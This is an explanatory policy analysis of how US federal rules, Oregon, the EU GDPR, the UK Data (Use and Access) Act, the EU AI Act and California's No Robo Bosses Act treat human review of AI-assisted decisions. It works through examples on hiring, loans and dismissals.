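Some variation is reasonable, since a hospital system will have more high-impact uses than a department that mostly uses AI for paperwork. But Health and Human Services (HHS) works in a field where OMB presumes many uses to be high-impact, and it didn't answer FedScoop's questions about the low figure. In July 2026 the department's inspector general opened an audit of how it governs AI, according to *HHS OIG launches audit of department's AI governance framework* in Becker's Hospital Review.

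Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified their determinations by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That standard is much easier to apply, but it would also cover the system that only finds a tax return in a loan file. An agency would then have to test and assess a search tool as thoroughly as a risk score, unless OMB also required less for minor uses.

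Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results at 28 agencies. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA hadn't finished the independent review of its only high-impact use. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two. Five departments, including Justice, HHS and DHS, had published no updated inventory and didn't respond to questions.

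A completed field shows only that an agency claims to have followed a practice, not how well. The inventories are better evidence of how agencies used the exceptions. The Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, and relabelled both as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, because a general writing assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision. But they also ended the agencies' duty to apply the minimum practices to these uses just as the deadline arrived.

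Waivers were rare, and FedScoop found one in use, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review, although it had classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. Agencies probably had little reason to seek waivers, because determining that a use is not high-impact exempts it from all seven practices, while a waiver covers only the practices it names and must be renewed every year.

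DHS made heavy use of determinations in January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, and added more in the update it published in late July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. DHS said it downgraded a visa database with facial recognition because the database served as an advanced search function and not as a principal basis for decisions.

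The pilot exemption also looks easy to stretch. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. If an agency can return a working system to pilot status without explanation, the limit on scale and duration does little to restrict use of the exemption.

ICE also retired an AI résumé-screening tool that it had first used in January 2026 and classed as high-impact. The inventory lists no reason. A month later, new guidance gave agencies a way to use similar tools without classing them as high-impact.

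### The hiring memo of August 2026

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets human resources policy for the federal government, wants agencies to use more AI in hiring and to cut the average hiring time to 80 days. In a blog post quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact.

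OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) gives agencies a test for whether AI output is a principal basis for a decision. It generally isn't if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work. OPM recognises that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use under M-25-21, but argues that the official's own review gives the decision a separate justification. California's rule for dismissals, which requires corroboration of an AI output, rests on a similar idea.

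OPM describes the test as "functional, not formal". A signature isn't enough. If officials in practice approve AI outputs without examining the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. This describes meaningful review better than M-25-21 does, because M-25-21's "suitable" oversight could mean almost anything.

However, OPM asks what justified the decision, not what influenced it. An official who sees a low score first may read the application less generously, then write down reasons drawn entirely from the application without realising that the score affected her. Her reasons would pass OPM's test, even though the applicant might have done better without the tool.

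Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT welcomed the memo's clear instructions but told FedScoop that a tool could strongly affect an outcome and still not be covered by the minimum practices. His main example was AI that summarises and assesses individual applicants.

OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but the views in it aren't official OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Each agency still has to make and document its own determination.

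### One ranking tool and 400 applicants

Suppose an agency advertises for a grants analyst and receives 400 applications. An AI tool scores each one against the crediting plan, a scoring guide the agency adopted before it advertised the job. A human resources specialist reviews the scores, corrects any she disagrees with and certifies the ranking. The top 20 applicants go to the hiring manager.

The agency must first presume that the tool is high-impact because it screens job applicants. The next step depends on what the agency can show about the specialist's review.

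| | If the tool stays high-impact | If the agency determines that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist's review | Helps to meet the duty of human oversight | Is the reason the tool escapes the minimum practices |
| Testing and monitoring | Required for performance and harmful effects | Checks on veterans' preference and disability access, before launch and periodically |
| Impact assessment and independent reviewer | Required | Not required by M-25-21 |
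| Training on the tool | Required | Not required by M-25-21 |
| Rejected applicants | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Existing ways to have an adverse eligibility decision reconsidered |

The specialist might do the same work whether the agency treats her review as one safeguard among several or as a replacement for the others.

To justify the determination, OPM expects each score to trace to specific parts of the crediting plan and the application. The specialist must consider the whole application, not only the AI's summary, and confirm that the score follows from the plan. Suppose the plan gives two points for each year of experience auditing grants, and the tool gives an applicant two points for a year at a charity. The specialist reads the cover letter, finds three more years of grant auditing at a state agency and raises the score to eight, which the plan and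 the application justify. If she had certified the two points without checking the application, the tool's output would have been a principal basis for the result even though she signed it.

At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 400 applications this way would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, so the tool would save the agency little time. If she read only the top 20, she would need five hours, but the other 380 applicants, quite possibly including the one in the example, would be ruled out by the AI score alone.

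OPM lets the official save some time by reviewing how the tool derived a score "in summary form". At two minutes per score, that would take about 13 hours. But the specialist would then depend on the tool to pick out the right passages, and in the example it had missed three years of experience.

Agencies may struggle to find even those hours. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture described keeping a human in the AI loop as "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026). An agency short of staff has the most to gain from a ranking tool but will find it hardest to supply the review that OPM's exemption depends on.

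I think OPM is right about what the specialist should do, but her review is a poor reason to drop the other safeguards. If the tool marks down people who took a career break, she would probably miss the bias, as the bank's complaints handler would, but testing the tool on several hundred applications could reveal it. Testing and monitoring could also show whether she corrects the tool's mistakes, which the agency relies on her to do when it drops the high-impact label.

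OPM partly anticipates this problem. Its sample wording for a determination refers to testing and monitoring, and commits the agency to reconsider if an audit shows that the review isn't working as described. Agencies don't have to use that wording, though.

As a check, the specialist could score 40 randomly chosen applications before seeing the tool's scores, which would take about ten hours. The agency could then compare how often she disagreed with the tool on those 40 and on the other 360. If she disagreed with 25% of the scores when she couldn't see them but only 2% when she could, her review would not be independent in any useful sense.

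The check only works if the agency keeps the tool's original scores. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that AI output can become a federal record when an agency relies on it in a decision or circulates it. The ranking would probably qualify, but agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next version. If the original scores were among those, the agency might keep the certified list but no record of what the specialist had changed. However, OPM requires each hiring action to remain documented and auditable, and an agency that took this seriously would keep both versions.

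### Oregon: a sign-off before release

Oregon's state government ties the review duty to the release of an output, which avoids the argument over principal basis. The state's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026), part of its policy on responsible AI use, requires a responsible person to review and approve AI output before it is distributed or a decision is made. An AI-generated letter reminding a resident to pay a licence fee would therefore need human review in Oregon, although a federal agency would be very unlikely to call the same letter high-impact.

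The reviewer must confirm that the output is factually correct and appropriate for use, and that she is willing to stand behind it. For low-risk internal work, Oregon asks her to scan the output and verify facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. For the fee letter, that would mean checking the amount and deadline against the resident's account.

Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that she is responsible for the output, and "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." This is a good prompt for someone about to send a letter she hasn't read. It is less useful against automation bias, because someone who wrongly trusts the letter will make the statement sincerely. The statement also doesn't establish whether she had enough time, or the authority to change the result. Without those, she could become what Elish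 calls a moral crumple zone, having agreed to take the blame.

Oregon agencies must document what needs review, who may do it and who gives final approval for each use. They must log individual reviews only if they consider it appropriate, and audit the log only if they consider it necessary. In many cases, an ordinary step such as sending a document or closing a ticket counts as the sign-off. This makes the rule easy enough to apply to everyday work, but it leaves much weaker evidence of a review than the British surveyors' written decision.

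For repetitive work, checking a sample may be enough. Oregon's example is optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text. If an agency scans 5,000 forms and staff find errors in four of the 200 they check, they should expect about 100 faulty forms in the batch. Like RICS, Oregon doesn't set a sample size or say what an agency should do about the errors it finds. An agency might accept a 2% error rate in an archive but not in a list of bank account numbers.

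Uses that Oregon flags as higher-risk need a more detailed account of the risks and review requirements, with concrete safeguards. The document doesn't list which uses to flag or set a minimum for the safeguards, so it offers less certainty than M-25-21 does for a tool that keeps its high-impact label.

A state agency that adopted the résumé-ranking tool would presumably flag it. The agency would then have to document the risks and safeguards however carefully the specialist read the applications, because in Oregon a thorough review fulfils the duty rather than removing it. Checking only a sample of the scores would also be hard to defend. A reviewer can compare extracted text with the scanned form, but a score depends partly on judgement, and an applicant could lose the job because of a score that nobody checked.

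## European and UK law on automated decisions and human oversight

Under the US hiring memo, an agency can drop several safeguards once an official has genuinely reviewed an AI tool's ranking. In Europe, the effect of human review depends on which of three laws applies, for companies as well as public bodies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts solely automated decisions about individuals. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and loosened this restriction in February 2026. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves and will require that someone can override the riskier ones. A bank that refuses a loan because of an AI score could fall under any of these laws.

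### GDPR Article 22: the limit on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. A streaming service's automatic film recommendations would not normally affect anyone enough to fall under the article.

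The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, although the text describes it as a right. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court explained that a company can break the rule even if the person affected never invokes it.

A company may take a solely automated decision of this kind in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
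- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, a law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. A company may base an automated decision on data about health, ethnic origin, religion or other specially protected matters only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also have safeguards in place.

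Human intervention usually comes after the decision. If the contract exception applies, a lender may use a model to refuse a loan without human involvement, provided a person reconsiders the case when the applicant asks. This lets applicants explain their circumstances, which serves the purpose of respect quite well, but it is less effective at catching errors because nobody reviews the refusals of applicants who don't ask.

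The company must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Without this information, an applicant would have little idea what to contest. Data protection authorities can fine a company that breaches Article 22 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

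*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method. It refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the lending decisions.

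If the bank had made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, Article 22 would have been little use to OQ. SCHUFA would then not have had to explain its scoring logic to her. The bank might have had to, but it had never seen SCHUFA's formula and so could not have explained it.

The CJEU closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that a credit score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a "determining role", and calculating it fell under Article 22. SCHUFA could continue calculating scores only if one of the exceptions applied. The German court seriously doubted that one did, because the national law on scoring covered only how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

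A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied heavily on the German court's description of what lenders did. The ruling doesn't set a refusal rate at which a score counts as determining the decision. A lender that refused 60% of low scorers after looking at their accounts would be a harder case than one that refused nearly all of them.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee at the end of the process. A loan officer may well have signed OQ's refusal, but if officers refused almost everyone with a low score, the score would probably still have counted as an automated decision. The US test of whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision is similar, except that American agencies mostly apply it to themselves.

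### What counts as meaningful involvement

The EU's data protection authorities set out a more direct test in guidelines revised in 2018. A company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a human. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data and have a real influence on the result. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output, the decision is still solely automated.

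Courts have applied the idea to dismissals as well as credit. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

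A reviewer's authority and competence are fairly easy to document. Whether she had any real influence on the decisions is harder to show, and how often she agreed with the model isn't enough to establish it. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 97% of the applicants whom its model scores below the cut-off of 50. They may be following the score without checking the applications, or they may be checking carefully and finding that the model is usually right.

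A more informative check is to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Someone with 49 points is barely riskier than someone with 50, so officers who used their own judgement should approve the two groups at similar rates. If they approve 4% of applicants with 49 points and 95% of those with 50, the model is making the decisions. The bank already has the data for this comparison, so a regulator could ask for it.

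The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the capital's local councils, published *Humans in the lead* (2026) with the law firm Shoosmiths. The report describes two legal functions of human review. Review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and data protection or public sector rules may also separately require it. So even if a council reviews a housing decision carefully enough that the limits on automated decisions don't apply, it may still have to meet other requirements on review and transparency.

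### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

 

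Companies no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify most solely automated decisions, though they still need an ordinary legal ground for using personal data.

The UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so a lender that relies heavily on a credit score will find it harder to show that its staff were meaningfully involved.

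When a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the company must have safeguards that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- enable her to make representations about it;
- enable her to obtain human intervention;
- enable her to contest it.

These safeguards largely match the rights that the EU guarantees when one of its exceptions applies. But an EU company must first find an exception, whereas a British company can start with the safeguards. This matters more for a business that has no contract with the person it assesses, such as the credit agency SCHUFA, than for a lender, which may be able to use the contract exception anyway. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

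The UK kept a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership. A company may not take a significant decision by automated means alone if it relies even partly on such data, unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or permitted by law. Few commercial lenders could show such an interest, so most would need consent. A lender could also come under this rule by accident if its model reads bank statements, which may include payments to a cancer clinic or a union.

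With Parliament's approval, ministers may make regulations stating that certain kinds of case do or do not involve meaningful human review. This could clarify the law, for instance by ruling out approvals that take a few seconds. But a government that wanted to help business could also declare a fairly superficial review meaningful, and people affected by those decisions would lose the four safeguards. Ministers may add to the safeguards but can't use these powers to remove any of the four.

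The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the guidance responds to the rapid adoption of AI as well as the change in the law. Breaches of the new articles carry the higher tier of UK fines, up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider package on digital rules. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of this change from an early compromise draft among member states. The package was still before the European Parliament when netzpolitik.org reported on it, so the EU has not yet followed the British approach.

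### AI Act Article 14: the ability to override

The AI Act deals with how companies build and run a system as well as the decisions it produces. Its human oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the online copy of *Article 14* at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things.

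| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for a bank's loan model |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the model learned mainly from salaried workers and predicts poorly for the self-employed |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Keep track of how often she overrules the model, and ask why if she never does |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 42 out of 100 is a chance of repayment or a rank among applicants |
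| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a loan despite a score of 42, without asking a manager |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halt automatic refusals and send new applications to staff |

None of this requires a person to approve every output. A bank whose model refuses 3,000 applications a week could send the refusals automatically while a trained supervisor, known as a human on the loop, monitors them and reverses any that look wrong. The provider must enable these abilities as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a riskier or more autonomous system will need stronger controls.

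Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a human be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can easily see that a company has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether she can still catch a mistake. He calls records of assignment and training a poor proxy for that ability.

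Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. That support could reasonably include enough time for oversight, but the Act sets no minimum. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. A deployer that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

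### Two people for a face match

The Act requires human confirmation of each result in one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, if cameras at a football stadium match a spectator's face to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

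Much of the protection comes from the requirement that the two people check the match "separately". If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. But if the second checker simply agrees after seeing the first one's approval, the rate stays at one in ten. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may also make the same mistake, so the true error rate will usually be somewhere between the two.

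The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to work for different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. The guard at the stadium's screen could therefore provide the first check.

EU or national lawmakers may remove the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

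### Later deadlines and the draft guidance

Most high-risk duties, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force. The National Law Review reports that this law moved the date for Annex III uses, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

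The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, and the Omnibus clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, the high-risk rules will apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank could therefore install a scoring model in 2027 and remain outside those rules as long as it made no significant design changes, although Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to the model's decisions throughout.

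A company might also hope to avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. The Act exempts some systems in the Annex III fields that don't materially influence decisions, such as a tool that only sorts incoming documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) proposes how to interpret these categories.

Bauer reads the draft as saying that a system stays high-risk if the person added to the process can't actually overturn its output. The law firm Arthur Cox describes a broader rule, under which human involvement has no effect on classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose or the field in which people use it. Freshfields, another law firm, also reports that human involvement can't exempt a system. On this view, a loan model would stay high-risk even if an experienced officer with full authority reworked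 every application.

The US hiring memo takes the opposite approach. The Commission's approach is safer because the duties to test and monitor the system apply however good the reviewer is, but it treats a bank that uses the score as one factor among many the same as a bank that follows it blindly. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, and the final wording may differ.

### Article 50: when reviewed text needs no label

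Article 50 requires deployers to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest has been generated or manipulated by AI. The duty does not apply if the text has both undergone human review or editorial control and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or company. A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

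The AI Omnibus left this duty in place, and the law firm Cobalt confirms that Article 50's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The only delay is for providers of systems already on the market by that date, who have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect.

Under these rules, Politico would have had to label its live convention summaries if it had published them in the EU, assuming the arbitrator was right that no human reviewed them. McClatchy's repackaged articles would probably be exempt, because staff check them and the newspaper is responsible for what it prints. A publisher can therefore choose between reviewing a text and labelling it.

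The exemption gives publishers a good reason to review, since many would rather not print an AI label. But Article 50 doesn't specify how closely the reviewer must read, and a company rather than a named editor can hold editorial responsibility. Without a label, readers can't tell whether a person wrote the article, checked it against the sources or only skimmed it. They would know more if publishers followed Impress's advice to label significant AI use even after review.

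### One refused loan under the three regimes

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros or pounds. The bank's AI model, bought from a software company, scores her 42 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50. The model has counted her former husband's debt from a joint account they closed after their divorce. A loan officer handles 120 low-scoring applications in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. The officer sees the score and the main reasons for it, doesn't open the account history, and confirms the refusal.

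| | EU GDPR | UK GDPR since February 2026 | EU AI Act from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the model refuse the loan alone? | Only if a contract, a law or explicit consent provides an exception | Yes, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | Yes, if people can oversee the system effectively |
| What can the applicant ask for afterwards? | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and contest the refusal | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the refusal | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
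| What changes if the officer reviews the case properly? | Article 22 no longer applies | The four safeguards no longer apply | On the draft guidance, the system remains high-risk |

In the EU, the refusal almost certainly counts as solely automated, because the officer had no real influence on it. The bank would probably rely on the contract exception. Regulators interpret "necessary" strictly, so the bank would have to explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't work. That is easier for a bank with thousands of applications a day than for one with twenty a week. If the exception applies, the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision, and she can explain that the debt isn't hers. If it doesn't apply, the bank has broken the law even if the score was accurate.

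If the 42 points had come from a credit agency and the bank nearly always followed such scores, the SCHUFA judgment would require the agency to have its own exception. The applicant could then ask the agency how it arrived at the score.

A British bank wouldn't need an exception to automate a loan decision unless the model used sensitive data. It would have to tell the applicant about the decision and let her challenge it, so an applicant who complains may end up in much the same position as one in the EU. In both places, a new reviewer who sees only the score and its main reasons would probably repeat the model's mistake. The reviewer needs the account history and the authority to approve the loan.

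Awkwardly, both versions of the GDPR would also give the applicant less protection if the officer had read the whole file and still refused. The decision would no longer be solely automated, so she would lose the specific right to have another person reconsider it. She could still ask the bank to correct inaccurate data, but she would first have to discover that the old debt was the problem.

The AI Act would put more weight on the system as a whole. The software company would have to design the model so that staff could understand and override it, and the bank would have to appoint a competent overseer. The bank could even replace the loan officer with a supervisor who monitored the refusals as they went out. She would probably miss this applicant's case among thousands, but she might notice that the model refused recently divorced people unusually often and suspend the model until the software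 company had fixed the fault. The GDPR would still apply to each refusal, so the bank would also need someone to reopen the cases of applicants who objected.

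## California's No Robo Bosses Act: corroborating a dismissal

California's No Robo Bosses Act, Senate Bill 947, specifically covers automated discipline and dismissal, whereas the Uber drivers in Amsterdam had to challenge their deactivation under a general data protection law. Governor Newsom signed the Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. When an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone, a person must corroborate the decision by finding evidence that supports it.

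### The two tiers

The Act covers any "automated decision system", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). Even a statistical formula that ranks workers by speed would count if managers use the ranking in decisions that materially affect people. The Act excludes calculators, databases and spam filters.

Under the first tier, an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Under the second, an employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other relevant information. The Act's examples of relevant information include supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses.

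If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds in the employee's file that he was on protected leave, the employer can't discipline him based on the flag.

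The reviewer has unusual power under the Act, because her conclusion binds the employer whatever her rank. But the Act doesn't require her to have any training, a minimum amount of time or independence from the manager who wants the dismissal, so that manager could be the reviewer.

If the employer fails to corroborate the system's output, it cannot use that output to justify the dismissal. The employer may still dismiss the employee on other evidence, and need not correct the system or check whether the same fault has affected anyone else.

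### A warehouse worker who scores 78

Suppose a warehouse uses software to measure how many items each worker picks per hour. The target is 100, and the software recommends dismissing anyone who averages below 80 over 20 shifts. One worker averages 78, and her manager intends to follow the recommendation.

The reviewer should start with the scan log, in which the worker averaged 96 items an hour on 12 shifts and 51 on the other eight. According to the roster, she spent those eight shifts in the bulky-goods aisle, where her colleagues average about 50. The score of 78 is accurate but misleading, so the company can't use it to dismiss her.

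The reviewer should also check whether the target itself is lawful. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) summarises an existing California law that requires employers to give new employees a written description of every quota they have to meet. The law also bars employers from punishing an employee for missing a quota that leaves no time for meal breaks, the bathroom or safety rules. If the worker's slow hours were the ones in which she took her breaks, the dismissal could violate that law even if the score were fair.

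A careless reviewer might mark the dismissal as corroborated after only recalculating the average from the log and getting 78 again. That check shows only that the software did the arithmetic correctly. The company could argue that this is enough, since the Act lets the reviewer use the data that produced the output, but she has to corroborate the decision itself. A supervisor's evaluation may add just as little if the supervisor wrote "below target" after looking at the same dashboard, because the reviewer would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

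The bill was stricter in June 2026, when it still required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must provide their own evidence, but that describes the June draft better than the final law. Under the final wording, a court will have to decide how far a reviewer may rely on the system's own data.

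### What the worker learns afterwards

If the reviewer ticks the box and the company dismisses the worker, it must give her a written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must be a separate document in plain language, and in Spanish if the warehouse routinely communicates with its staff in Spanish. It must tell her that:

- the company primarily relied on an automated system;
- a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
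- she can contact a particular person to learn more about the decision and her right to a description of her data;
- the company may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

The company doesn't have to include the score, the reviewer's name or the evidence the reviewer found. The worker can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used, with details about other people anonymised. If the answer listed her rate on each shift and the aisle she worked in, she would probably spot the problem at once. She would learn almost nothing from an answer such as "scan data from 20 shifts". The Act sets no deadline for the reply.

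All of this comes too late to prevent the dismissal. The Act gives the worker no right to respond before the company decides, to correct her data or to appeal to another person. She may well be the only one who knows why her rate fell on those eight shifts, so asking her first would be an easy way to improve the review.

### What California dropped after the veto

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the Act, got a broader bill, SB 7, through the legislature in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and to a limit on the use of customer ratings. He also wanted to see first how well forthcoming state privacy regulations would work.

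| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | 30 days before an employer first uses a system for almost any employment decision except hiring | None |
| Job applicants | Employer must tell them if it uses a system in hiring for the post | No notice |
| Register | Employer keeps a current list of its systems | None |
| Customer ratings | May not be the only or main input | No specific limit |
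| Independent contractors | Covered, including when a platform deactivates their accounts | Not covered |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months of the worker's data behind the decision | A description of the data |
| If the reviewer finds the output wrong | No stated consequence | Employer may not use the output |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

SB 947 is stricter than SB 7 in places, as the last two rows show. SB 7 would have required a reviewer to look at the output and any other relevant information, but the employer could have gone ahead with the dismissal whatever the reviewer found.

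The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that a late set of amendments replaced "worker" with "employee", removed deactivation, and reduced the copy of the data to a description. They also changed the Labor Commissioner's duty to enforce the law into a power to do so.

Lawmakers also dropped a ban on predicting workers' behaviour, beliefs or intentions in order to make employment decisions about them. The Assembly committee had described software with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which flags groups of staff who may be likely to organise. The June draft would have barred employers from using a system to predict *or* punish an employee's exercise of legal rights. The final law replaces "or" with "and", so an employer that makes such a prediction but takes no adverse action does not seem to violate this Act.

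### The case for and against the law

Supporters of the bill, led by the California Federation of Labor Unions, argued that automated management is already common and harmful. Their letter to the Assembly committee cited Amazon warehouses, where they said algorithmic speed quotas had forced workers to skip bathroom breaks. It also cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about staff, and 20% of those managers, or 12% of all those surveyed, let it decide without human input. The survey is weak evidence about California, but even a much lower figure would mean many dismissals without a person involved.

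The committee's own example better shows why corroboration could help. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score safe driving, and some drivers lost bonuses because the system penalised them when other cars cut them off. A person who watched the footage could have seen whose fault it was. The Act might not have helped these drivers, though, because withholding a bonus isn't clearly discipline.

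Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had welcomed the veto of SB 7, which CalChamber (2025) criticised for its "sweeping approach". They also opposed SB 947, arguing that it covered low-risk tools and businesses of every size, that any misstep could lead to costly litigation, and that it would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias. They accepted that dismissing people solely on the basis of an algorithm's output was a legitimate concern, but said the bill was not tailored to it.

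The final law addresses much of this criticism because its review and notice duties apply only to discipline and dismissal. The point about small businesses still has some force, since the Act has no minimum employer size. A café with six staff and an attendance app has the same duties as a warehouse chain. But the café will rarely dismiss anyone, and checking a rota before doing so isn't a heavy burden.

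### When does an employer "primarily rely" on a score?

The Act doesn't define "primarily relies", and litigation is likely to test that gap, according to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026). *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, an earlier note on SB 7 by the law firm Fisher Phillips, pointed out that it was unclear where relying "primarily" on a system became relying "solely" on it.

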